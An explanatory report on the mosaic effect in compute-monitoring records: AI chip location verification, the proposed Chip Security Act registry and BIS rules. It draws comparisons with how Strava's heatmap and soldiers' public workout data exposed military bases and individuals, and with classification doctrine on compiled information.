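# Aggregation and the mosaic effect in compute monitoring data

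## What is the mosaic effect, and what records does compute monitoring produce?

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that reveal little separately reveal something sensitive when combined. Lawyers and intelligence officers have argued about it for decades, mostly over paper files. It now applies to computing power too, because governments and chip makers are starting to keep compute monitoring data, which records who holds AI chips, where the chips are and how they are used. The main motive is to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips into China, but the data may also give somebody a list of where much of the world's computing power is.

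A single record from such a list might show that a server with eight AI chips is in a particular data centre in Singapore. A rival government would learn almost nothing from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* uses this point to criticise chip tracking, arguing that location alone doesn't show whether a chip in a Singapore server is running regional cloud services for a US company or belongs to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. But if the rival obtained every such record for Singapore, with the customer's name on each, the other records would supply context that the first one lacks. Its analysts could count the chips, identify the few buildings that hold thousands of them, and see who rents the space.

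"Aggregation" here can mean compiling or summarising, which usually have opposite effects on sensitivity. Compiling gathers records into one collection, called a compilation, in which every entry stays readable. A compilation can be more sensitive than any of its entries, and US rules even allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items. Summarising replaces the entries with totals, averages or a map, usually to make the data safe to share. For example, a list of the servers in Singapore that contain AI chips is a compilation, and the total number of chips in those servers is a summary. A summary can still be sensitive. The total may itself be what a rival wants to know, and a map may reveal information about the individuals whose data it combines. The fitness company Strava exposed military bases this way when it published a heatmap of its users' exercise.

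### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous multiplications that neural networks require. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 model, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second.

A cluster is a large group of servers on a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. The network matters as much as the number of chips. Ten thousand chips in one hall can train a large model together, but they would be far less useful for that if they were scattered across a few hundred offices. A list of where chips are is therefore more informative than a count of them.

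A training run is the process in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal parameters, often for weeks or months on end. Its size is simple arithmetic:

total operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An outsider can do this calculation. The number of chips comes from location records, the time from usage records, and an engineer can guess the share of top speed fairly well.

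*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is the computing power of one to two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Nobody knows the true number because some smuggling goes undetected.

### The records and their holders

Compute monitoring produces several kinds of record, some as old as the chip trade and others only proposed in draft legislation.

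| Record | What it contains | Who holds it, or would | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Buyer, seller, quantity, declared destination | Chip designers, server makers, distributors, resellers; the US Commerce Department for licensed exports | Exist |
| Serial numbers | The identity of one chip or server | Manufacturers and owners | Exist |
| Shipment trackers | The route of selected consignments | US authorities | Exist, for suspect shipments |
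| Inspection reports | Chips found at a stated address | Commerce; exporters or outside auditors under some proposals | Exist as overseas checks; periodic audits proposed |
| Ping results | The greatest possible distance from a trusted server | Companies, with reports of failures to Commerce | Proposed; prototypes work |
| Customer identity | End-user, parent company, ownership | Exporters and data centres; Commerce in licence files | Exists; a November 2026 rule widened it |
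| Hours run and power drawn | Activity of each chip | Data-centre operators, and to some extent vendors | Exist commercially |
| Commerce's chip record | Location and current end-user of each exported chip | Commerce | Proposed, and optional |

Existing records are scattered. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, as the researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, and each firm sees its own part of that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and checks on foreign buyers. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau had no reliable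 way to know where chips end up after the initial export. US authorities have tried to fill part of this gap by secretly putting tracking devices into shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Usage records, by contrast, are plentiful, and companies keep them for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Data-centre operators log the power draw and temperature of each GPU to keep the machines in working order. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of chip tracking, argues that location checks are mild compared with this logging, and concedes that power patterns "could reveal AI training schedules". If power logs show when a company trains its models, a dataset that joins them to chip locations is much more sensitive than a list of addresses.

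Vendors are also beginning to offer tools that let customers monitor chip performance across multiple data centres. Nvidia announced one, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Fleet Intelligence is a commercial product that no regulator asked for, but a customer that uses it at all its sites has compiled location and usage records in one place.

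The serial number in the table does not by itself reveal what a chip does or who owns it. But anyone who obtains the records, with or without authorization, can use it to match the chip's sale to its inspection report and power log. Without some such identifier, the other records remain unlinked.

It has not been decided who will hold the new records. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who uses it or what they use it for. BIS could carry out each check itself, or leave it to the exporting company or to an independent auditor accredited by the government, though no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar favours private actors because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. That is a sensible reason to have private actors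 do the checks, and it also affects how safe the records would be. With private checkers, the records start out spread over many firms with uneven security, whereas a central collection would give a thief one target, held by an agency that already struggles with its systems.

### How far a ping can place a chip

In 2026 Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation as ways to check where a chip is. Geolocation can rely on GPS satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timed signals. They judged only physical inspections and timed signals to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs.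 Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them, though he added that the signals have serious limitations.

The method of timed signals is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place, the "landmark", sends a message to the chip. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

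greatest distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer comes back after 2 ms, the signal spent at most 1 ms on the way out, and the chip is within about 200 km of the server. It may well be much nearer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. (A straight radio link through air would be faster, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector might allow for 300 km.)

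Cheating is hard because a smuggler cannot make a chip's reply arrive sooner than physics permits. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away than it is. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from a landmark in Singapore, would need at least 26 ms to reply over fibre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timed signals as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export control. The signature is the weak spot, because somebody who extracts a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

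The ping is therefore good enough for catching smugglers but poor for finding a data centre. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece, and around Singapore it includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Better-placed landmarks shrink the circle. CAIS Action Fund gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km), which corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 ms. That is still too imprecise to aim a missile or even a satellite camera.

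A registry is unlikely to hold the ping alone, however. The exporter or the operator will normally have declared an address, and once a clerk puts the two in one row, that row gives a location as exact as the address. A recent ping also makes the address more credible, so a rival who steals the registry has much less reason to suspect that the address is false or out of date than if the list held only declarations. Regular pings show when a chip first came online and when it stopped responding, though not what it was computing. They reveal little about the time before a chip comes online because, as Avellar notes, the method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

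### The Chip Security Act

Most of the proposed records in the table come from one bill, the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's version would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days, as Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, points out in the critique *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

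The bill does not impose pings. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists what may count as a mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories on site, at the approved destination
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
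- ping-based location verification
- any other method or combination that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The choice between an audit and an attestation greatly affects what data exists. An audit leaves a building-level inventory on file. An attestation can be a single signed statement that nothing is missing, although the company presumably needs its own full inventory before signing. Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and by company, so the records would probably be exact for some places and sparse for others.

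The bill's supporters say very little data would reach the government. CAIS Action Fund, writing about an earlier version, says companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill's provision on routine reporting has become weaker since March. The committee text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to write a rule under which companies report every failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June amendment, the rule only "may include" such a duty.

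But both texts also contain the clause that matters most for the mosaic effect, which allows Commerce to "maintain a record" of the chips, with the location and current end-user of each. The June amendment also allows the department to require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. This record would effectively be a compute registry, so the assurance that data stay with companies holds only as long as Commerce doesn't use this power. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help enforce the law now and could help verify an international treaty on AI later. IAPS likewise recommends pairing timed signals with a central chip registry. Both are right that a complete record would be more useful to inspectors, but its completeness would also make it more useful to a spy.

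The June amendment partly protects the record by applying the confidentiality provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce keeps licensing files from the public. This protection covers requests for disclosure but not theft, and the clause on the record does not limit how detailed the entries may be.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. A registry under it would list American chips in places such as Singapore, Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, including those in US companies' foreign data centres, but not chips in the United States. If China stole the registry, it would learn more about America's partners than about the United States.

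The bill's prospects improved quickly towards the end of 2026. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had objected that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence package, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of that package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that day, in *US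 House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted. The December wording may differ from the June amendment in its details, the most important being whether Commerce keeps its power to maintain a record.

### The November 2026 rule and the 2024 proposal

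Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has created new records without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to ensure that companies cannot circumvent existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). For example, a Chinese firm that cannot buy advanced chips can still rent time on them in Malaysia, and the rule is meant to control such rentals.

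Two of the rule's provisions generate data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Most lawful sales to those five countries will therefore produce either a licence file or a report. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership, to know whether they need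 this licence.

These customer files may reveal more than the location records. A location record shows which building a chip is in, and an ownership file identifies who the computing there is done for. A data centre that complies with the rule will hold both, though the rule does not require anyone to combine them.

An earlier proposal would have gone further and applied within the United States. In September 2024, under President Biden, BIS proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The executive order behind the proposal asked for the location and total computing power of each such cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further. It would have covered perhaps a few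 dozen sites, far fewer entries than a registry of every exported chip. But those entries would have given the address and capacity of each of the largest AI clusters in the country, so a rival would have needed very little other information to combine with them.

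## How did the Strava heatmap expose military bases?

Strava is a social network where runners, cyclists and other athletes share GPS recordings of their exercise. On 1 November 2017 the company published a new version of its Global Heatmap, which drew these recordings as glowing lines on a dark map of the world. It used six times as much data as the 2015 version, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Strava releases updated Global Heatmap* (2017). The cycling site road.cc reported Strava's own figures of over a billion activities from more than 10 million people, or three trillion GPS points. The heatmap was a summary in which Strava had merged the tracks and removed the names, so a viewer saw only where people had been active.

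Nearly three months later, on 27 January 2018, Nathan Ruser, a student of international security at the Australian National University, wrote on Twitter that "US Bases are clearly identifiable and mappable". (His tweet put the number of GPS points at 13 trillion, more than four times Strava's figure.) *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reports that Ruser posted images of what looked like American forward operating bases in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria and a guard's route in a Russian area of operations there. It adds that other people soon compared the map with Google Maps and old news reports, and picked out a French base in Niger, an Italian one in Djibouti and suspected CIA sites. DW's *Running app too revealing?* listed several places in Iraq, including Taji, north of Baghdad, and al-Asad in Anbar province.

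The heatmap showed the perimeter and internal roads of some bases. It also showed what appeared to be routes that troops took outside the fence, which the Australian broadcaster SBS pointed out could help someone plan an ambush. But it gave no names or times of day, and it merged activity from 2015 to September 2017, as AP reported, so nobody could use it to follow a current patrol.

The Pentagon learned of the problem that weekend and began to review its training and rules, according to Army Times (2018). The Department of War's *New Policy Prohibits GPS Tracking in Deployed Settings* reports that in August Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan prohibited the use of GPS functions in deployed locations. The ban covered soldiers' own devices as well as government ones, but only in "locations designated as operational areas" (quoted in Garamone, *New DOD policy prohibits GPS-enabled devices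 in deployed settings*).

Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, acknowledged that soldiers and aid workers might have shared their location "in areas without other activity density". After pressure from US lawmakers, the company changed the map. According to the privacy association IAPP, only registered users would see street-level detail, the map would show only areas that several people used, and Strava would refresh it monthly and remove data marked private.

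Requiring a minimum number of users is a standard tool of disclosure control, the methods statisticians use to publish totals without revealing individual contributors. It protects a lone jogger but does much less for a base, where dozens of soldiers may run the same loop, because the army wants to hide the presence of the whole group.

### How Strava drew the map

Grootens (2020), in *Blind maps and blue dots*, a doctoral thesis on mapmaking, explains how the company got from GPS recordings to glowing lines. In simplified form, the steps were:

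1. Strava discarded recordings at car or plane speed, and exercise that went nowhere, such as gym sessions.
2. It divided the map into square tiles, about 30 million of them at the closest zoom level, because it could not render so much data in one go.
3. It moved every GPS point at random within about two metres. Some phones shift a position onto the nearest road, which would otherwise have produced unnaturally thin lines.
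4. It drew the tracks as pixels and counted how many passed through each pixel.
5. It set each pixel's brightness by how its count ranked among the counts in the tile.

The bases stood out because of the last step. Image editors call it histogram equalization, and in its simplest form the rule is

brightness of a pixel = active pixels in the tile with the same count or a lower one ÷ all active pixels in the tile

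Suppose a city tile and a desert tile each have five active pixels. The city tile's busiest pixel is on a riverside path that people have run 20,000 times. The desert tile's busiest pixel is on the perimeter road of a small base, where three soldiers have each run ten laps.

| Passes, city pixel | Passes, desert pixel | Brightness of both, scaled by tile | City pixel on one world scale | Desert pixel on one world scale |
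|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 900 | 2 | 40% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 60% | 15% | 0.025% |
| 8,000 | 12 | 80% | 40% | 0.06% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.15% |

Tile-by-tile scaling makes the three soldiers' road as bright as the riverside path. The last two columns instead divide each count by the largest count in either tile, which would make the whole base practically black.

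The real map was less extreme than this. Strava tuned the scaling so that neighbouring tiles would join smoothly, and the setting it chose filtered out the faintest activity. But the company had deliberately rejected a single scale for the whole world, because it would have shown only the most popular places. It also said the resulting map "looks really nice". Grootens concludes that the map is quantitatively accurate within a tile but not as a whole.

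The scaling therefore hid how many people had used a route but preserved its location, which is the more sensitive information for a military base. Publishing the total number of runs in Afghanistan would do an army little harm, but showing the exact route around an outpost does much more, even if only a few people ran it.

### Why the bases stood out

The bases probably stood out mainly because so few people around them used Strava. In New York, a soldier's run would disappear among millions of others. In Aden, Yemen, the reported site of a Patriot missile battery was the only place with noticeable Strava activity, according to *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map*, a guide published by the investigative group Bellingcat as the story broke. The Twitter user who spotted the battery said that finding sensitive sites took less than a minute.

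Those surroundings were dark partly because few local people used Strava. Its users were disproportionately Western, so a bright line in rural Afghanistan probably came from foreigners, and most of the foreigners there were soldiers. Grootens recounts that in 2013 the US Army gave fitness trackers to some of its personnel to promote a healthier lifestyle. Other armies avoided this exposure because their soldiers used different apps or none. Bellingcat found only a little activity at the Kuzminsky firing range, near the Ukrainian border, although thousands of Russian troops had passed through it in the three years before the discovery.

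Soldiers on a small base also have few places to run, so they run around the same perimeter day after day. Hundreds of laps trace the outline of the base, even if the filter may remove the faint line left by a single lap. Moving each point by two metres does not hide a loop a kilometre long.

A bright outline on the heatmap is only a clue until somebody checks it against other information. For the site in Aden, older satellite images on Google Earth showed rapid construction since 2014. Wikimapia, a map that its users annotate, showed an oil well and a gas pipeline beside an isolated patch of light in Syria. Without such checks, people made mistakes. Bellingcat warned about a geometric pattern in the Nevada desert that resembled a secret missile site but was Burning Man, a festival whose visitors build a temporary city every year. The heatmap also showed activity in the Atlantic at exactly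 zero degrees latitude and longitude, almost certainly from faked coordinates.

These conditions can also arise outside running. A map of AI computing could expose a large data centre in the same way if the surrounding region had little other computing.

### From a front door to a name

Strava's 2018 changes did not make the heatmap anonymous. In *Heat Marks the Spot* (2023), Childs, Nolting and Das, three computer scientists at North Carolina State University, used it to find individual users' home addresses. They relied on the short stretch between the road and a front door, which usually only one household uses, even though hundreds of runners may use the road.

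Over a month, the researchers took 491,463 screenshots of the map, covering Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina. They then had to separate the paths to houses from the much brighter roads. Strava let viewers filter the map by type of activity, and because almost nobody swims in a residential street, the swimming map showed the same roads and houses without any heat. The researchers used it to erase the roads from the running and cycling map. The remaining heat marked 143,799 places where somebody had left the road for a house.

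The heatmap had no names, so the researchers got them from Strava's user search. Searching for a city returned the users who listed it as their home and the number of activities each had posted. The researchers looked these people up in public voter records and kept the 11,165 whom they could match to a single address. For 31.7% of them, the address was within 100 metres of one of the points from the map. The chance was higher for people who posted more, and reached 37.5% for a user with the average 308 activities.

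These rates probably overstate how many homes the method found, because with so many points on residential streets, some homes will lie within 100 metres of one by chance. The researchers checked 20 matches by hand and confirmed 17. Of the other three, one user lived near a trail, one had a neighbour who had produced the heat, and in one case the heat was too faint to see. If the same proportion held for all the matches, the true rate would be about 27%, though 20 is a small sample. Outdated voter records would have had the opposite effect by hiding some correct matches.

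A match gives an attacker who knows a runner's name and city a list of points to visit, rather than the address itself. The list grows with the size of the city and is too long to be practical in large ones. In 262 of the 638 cities, an attacker would need no more than 20 visits, but would still fail to find an average user 62.5% of the time.

The method worked on private accounts too. Strava lets users hide the start and end of their runs from other people, but since 2022 it had included those hidden stretches in its "de-identified aggregated data". Childs and colleagues proposed leaving out the strip between the house and the road, or applying the hidden zones to the heatmap. They also proposed a minimum number of users for each path. Strava had promised in 2018 to show only areas with several users, so it may have counted users per street or district rather than on the last few metres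 to a door.

### Named profiles

Many later stories about Strava and soldiers rely on the profiles and workouts that users publish under their own names, often with exact routes and times, and have little to do with the heatmap. These are individual records, and anyone who collects enough of them has a compilation.

People noticed this within a day of Ruser's tweet. Paul Dietrich, a researcher and activist, found that he could extract lists of everyone who had travelled a given route. According to Hsu, he said he had used such data to follow a French soldier from an overseas deployment back to his home. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert, described how Chinese analysts might find unknown bases in Taiwan by picking a soldier who exercised at a known missile base and following his account as his duties took him elsewhere.

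Journalists have since identified many people this way. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Nick Waters of Bellingcat named 14 members of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, at their Hereford base in 2020. In 2022 the Israeli group FakeReporter identified 100 people at six secret Israeli bases, after fake runs exposed the accounts of real users there. Layton reported for the radio station LBC that in 2026 reporters found nearly 520 people who had shared their exercise at sensitive UK military sites, and traced one to a particular nuclear submarine.

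Changing the heatmap could not have prevented any of this. The remedies are privacy settings and military discipline, but the discipline has been poor.

### Fitness, phone and map data in the Iran war

On 12 August 2026, nearly six months into the war between the United States and Iran, Sky News published an investigation into Strava use at US bases in the Middle East. It found more than 1,300 users who had logged workouts at military sites in the region, most under their real names (Slayton, *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, 2026). An expert told Sky that Strava had been a "very well-documented intelligence-gathering vector for over eight years", as quoted by the British defence think tank RUSI (*Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran*, 2026).

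Two cases from the investigation suggest a link between the posted runs and Iranian attacks. In one, at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops stopped posting runs in March and resumed in April, mostly around the barracks. *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), an article from China's Red Star News (红星新闻), reports that 76% of the runs at the base began or ended at the same housing block on its eastern side. An Iranian missile attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers in July.

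In the other case, a US Navy contractor in Manama, Bahrain, regularly recorded runs around the naval base. He left when Iran attacked the base at the start of the war. After two days without a run he began posting laps at a hotel in the city, and six days later Iran bombed the hotel, according to *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). 红星新闻 reports that two Pentagon employees were injured.

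The Jordanian case is weak evidence that Iran used Strava. Soldiers tend to start their runs where they sleep, so an attack on housing will nearly always match the running data, whether or not the attacker used it. Iran was also attacking housing elsewhere. Earlier in the war, a Washington Post review, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found damage to what looked like barracks, hangars or warehouses at more than half of the US bases it examined. William Goodhind, an investigator with an open-access research project, told the Post that Iran had deliberately targeted accommodation at multiple sites. If so, Iran might well have hit the barracks at Muwaffaq Salti without using Strava.

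The hotel is more suggestive because it was not a military building and the contractor had only just moved there. But it is one match from a search of more than 1,300 accounts, and Iran had other ways to learn that Americans were staying in a hotel. According to 红星新闻, for instance, Iran was collecting reports of US troop movements from residents of Jordan and Kuwait over social media.

A special operations expert told Sky that Iran was "almost certainly" using Strava to track US forces, but an unnamed US official denied that data tracking had played an important part in the attacks. Neither has published evidence, and Iran has not confirmed using the app to choose targets.

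Official statements are firmer about commercial location data, which brokers collect from ordinary phone apps and resell. On 28 May 2026 the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) released a letter from 14 members of Congress, along with written answers that US Central Command had given on 14 April. The command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting such data "to target or surveil" US personnel. The lawmakers called this the first confirmation that adversaries were using such data to target Americans in an active war zone. That is slightly stronger than the command's wording, which leaves open that some of the reports concerned only surveillance. The answers also do not name Iran or Strava, or connect the data to any particular strike. Satter (2026) noted in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using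 location data, Pentagon says* that the lawmakers had asked for more detail and had not received it.

Purchased location data can reveal this kind of information. In 2024, journalists obtained a free sample from a US broker containing 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that appeared to have spent time at or near 11 military sites in Germany. The Office of Senator Wyden letter also describes a 2016 demonstration in which a contractor tracked phones from US special operations bases to a disused cement factory in Syria that American forces were reportedly using as a staging area.

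Reports from July 2026 describe two further sources of information. According to the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026), someone repeatedly attacked Middle Eastern mobile networks to locate the phones of US personnel, both before the war and in its first days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned troops that Iran was using photographs and videos from their phones to judge how well its strikes had worked. The Jerusalem Post's *US commander warns troops online videos help Iran target American bases* quotes his warning that detailed disclosures could be "an immediate green light" for a second and worse attack. Cooper named Iran, but he was writing about images, not fitness data.

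In November, Bellingcat's *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) reported that Google Maps showed public labels, which require no tracking, on facilities inside four heavily damaged bases in Kuwait, Jordan and Qatar. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, the labels marked the main headquarters and a gym, both of which Iranian strikes destroyed. User reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. Experts told Vandermeersch that such information could have helped Iran choose targets, but that Iran had other intelligence. Earlier news reports had described Russia supplying some, including satellite imagery. Like the barracks in Jordan, a headquarters is an obvious target, so its destruction doesn't show how Iran learned its location.

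It is therefore well established that an enemy could use public and commercial data to learn where Americans slept and gathered. Central Command's answers are good evidence that adversaries used commercial location data. The claim that Iran used Strava to select any target is still an inference, but it is plausible because the data was free and Iran had good reason to look at it.

### Were the bases already visible?

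The usual objection is that the heatmap revealed very little, because anyone could already find the bases in satellite images. The British defence ministry made a similar argument when reporters found the runners at UK sites. A spokesperson told Sky News that fitness apps were not an operational threat and that the locations of the bases were already public.

The objection is mostly right about location. Bellingcat judged in 2018 that local reports had already revealed most, if not all, of the supposedly secret sites. There may be exceptions, since Slayton credits the 2018 map with exposing a previously unknown American base in Niger, and 凤凰网 reports that some of the bases in the 2026 data do not appear on public maps. The heatmap also saved analysts time in finding sites that satellites had already photographed, because an analyst who doesn't know where to look must search an enormous area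 of desert.

A satellite image shows buildings, but it usually can't show which of them people sleep in or which road a patrol prefers. The heatmap revealed some of this by showing the routes people repeated, and the named profiles added dates, times and identities. The hotel in Manama was on every map of the city, but the contractor's runs revealed that an American from the naval base had moved into it. Similarly, satellite images of a large data centre show the building but reveal little about what the chips inside are computing.

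## How do harmless records combine into something sensitive?

In 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then produced the country's nuclear weapons, warned in a monthly bulletin that a collection of apparently unclassified data could reveal classified information, for example "through association" or "by revealing a significant quantity or rate". Quist (1991), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quoted the passage in *Classification of Compilations of Information* while arguing against classifying collections of unclassified facts.

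The AEC gave production, processing and shipping records as an example of a revealing quantity. Each record covered so little material, or so short a period, that officials treated it as unclassified or nearly so. But anyone with enough of them could work out totals that did need protection. The AEC therefore told officials to classify enough of the records that the rest could not add up to anything revealing. It used "association" to mean that some technical data is harmless until a reader learns which secret programme it belongs to.

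Officials, judges and computer scientists later described at least three other ways that harmless records can combine into something sensitive. These depend on whether a list is complete, whether it is official and how it changes over time.

### Five ways to combine records

The simplest way is to add many small quantities into a total that nobody disclosed. Dividing that total by the time the records cover gives a rate. For example, an invoice for 32 servers with eight AI chips each records one ordinary purchase, but four hundred such invoices to the same buyer add up to 102,400 chips. If the chips are H100s, the buyer has enough for a cluster that companies would have had to report under the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal.

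Linking means joining two records through a field they share, such as a serial number or an address, to learn a relationship that neither record contains. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives the example of an organisation called XYZ whose specialty is secret. A database lists a cover story, "Language", as the specialty, but also gives XYZ's real phone number. A user without clearance can use the number to find people who probably work there, look up their specialties, and guess what XYZ does.

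Completeness matters because a full list also shows what is absent. A rival with the complete record of exported American chips can infer from the lack of any entries in Brazil that no chips have lawfully gone there, whereas the same gap in a random sample of location records would reveal very little. *NCSC Technical Report*, a mid-1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of a communications network. Knowing about one or two broken circuits doesn't help an attacker much, but an attacker who knows every broken circuit also knows which ones still work, and may find that the whole network temporarily depends on one of them.

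It is hard to say when a list becomes complete enough to be sensitive. In a later chapter, also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist describes a rule for secure communications equipment. Single inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list for a facility was classified. He asks whether "substantially complete" means 75%, 95% or 99%. He also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, and nobody can say how to treat a list of 23 or 499 silos.

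Official confirmation lets outsiders rely on what they had only guessed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recognised this in guidance quoted by Quist. It wrote that compilations of unclassified information are generally unclassified, but the fact that a compilation "represents an official evaluation" or is complete for its purpose may be classified.

Confirmation matters more when a rival's plan depends on several guesses at once. Suppose an analyst has picked out ten buildings as large AI data centres and is 60% sure of each. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

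0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

An official list of the same ten addresses raises that chance to nearly 100%, even though it gives the analyst no new addresses.

Records that show change over time can reveal plans and reactions that a single snapshot would not. In a 1978 case described in Quist's chapter, somebody asked the National Security Council for a list of the titles of its study and decision memoranda since January 1969. The council refused to release even the many titles that were unclassified, arguing that a foreign analyst could use the full set to see which issues worried the government and how it reacted to world events. The court agreed that the list was classified, but left open a future request for the same titles in "scrambled" order. It was apparently concerned that the original sequence would let a reader match the memoranda to the news. Similarly, two copies of a compute registry made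 three months apart would show which data centres were filling up.

Records often combine in more than one of these ways at once. For instance, a named contractor's Strava runs in Bahrain linked him to a naval base, and a change in his routine then showed that he had moved to a hotel.

### Inference and the agency phone book

Computer scientists studied the problem in the 1980s while designing military databases for users with different security clearances. Every entry in such a database has a classification level, and the software shows each user only the entries at or below their clearance. Even if the software makes no mistakes, a user may infer a secret from the entries they are allowed to see.

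This is the inference problem: permitted answers imply a forbidden one. Sometimes the implication is strictly logical. In other cases the user must fill a gap with a plausible assumption, or can only conclude that the secret is probably true. Ashby and colleagues present a definition by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who worked on these databases. For any user, let INVISIBLE be the data that the user may not see, and KNOWN the data that the user has learned, whether from the database or from elsewhere. There is an inference problem if the two sets overlap:

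KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅

Suppose a database lets everyone see that a project occupies all of Hall 3 and that Hall 3 draws 40 megawatts, but keeps the project's power use secret. Anyone who looks up both facts can work out the project's power use, even though the database never displays it. The definition is easy to state but nearly impossible to apply in full, because KNOWN, the information a user already has, includes whatever the user has read in a newspaper or heard from a colleague. For this reason, Ashby and colleagues accept that no general solution exists.

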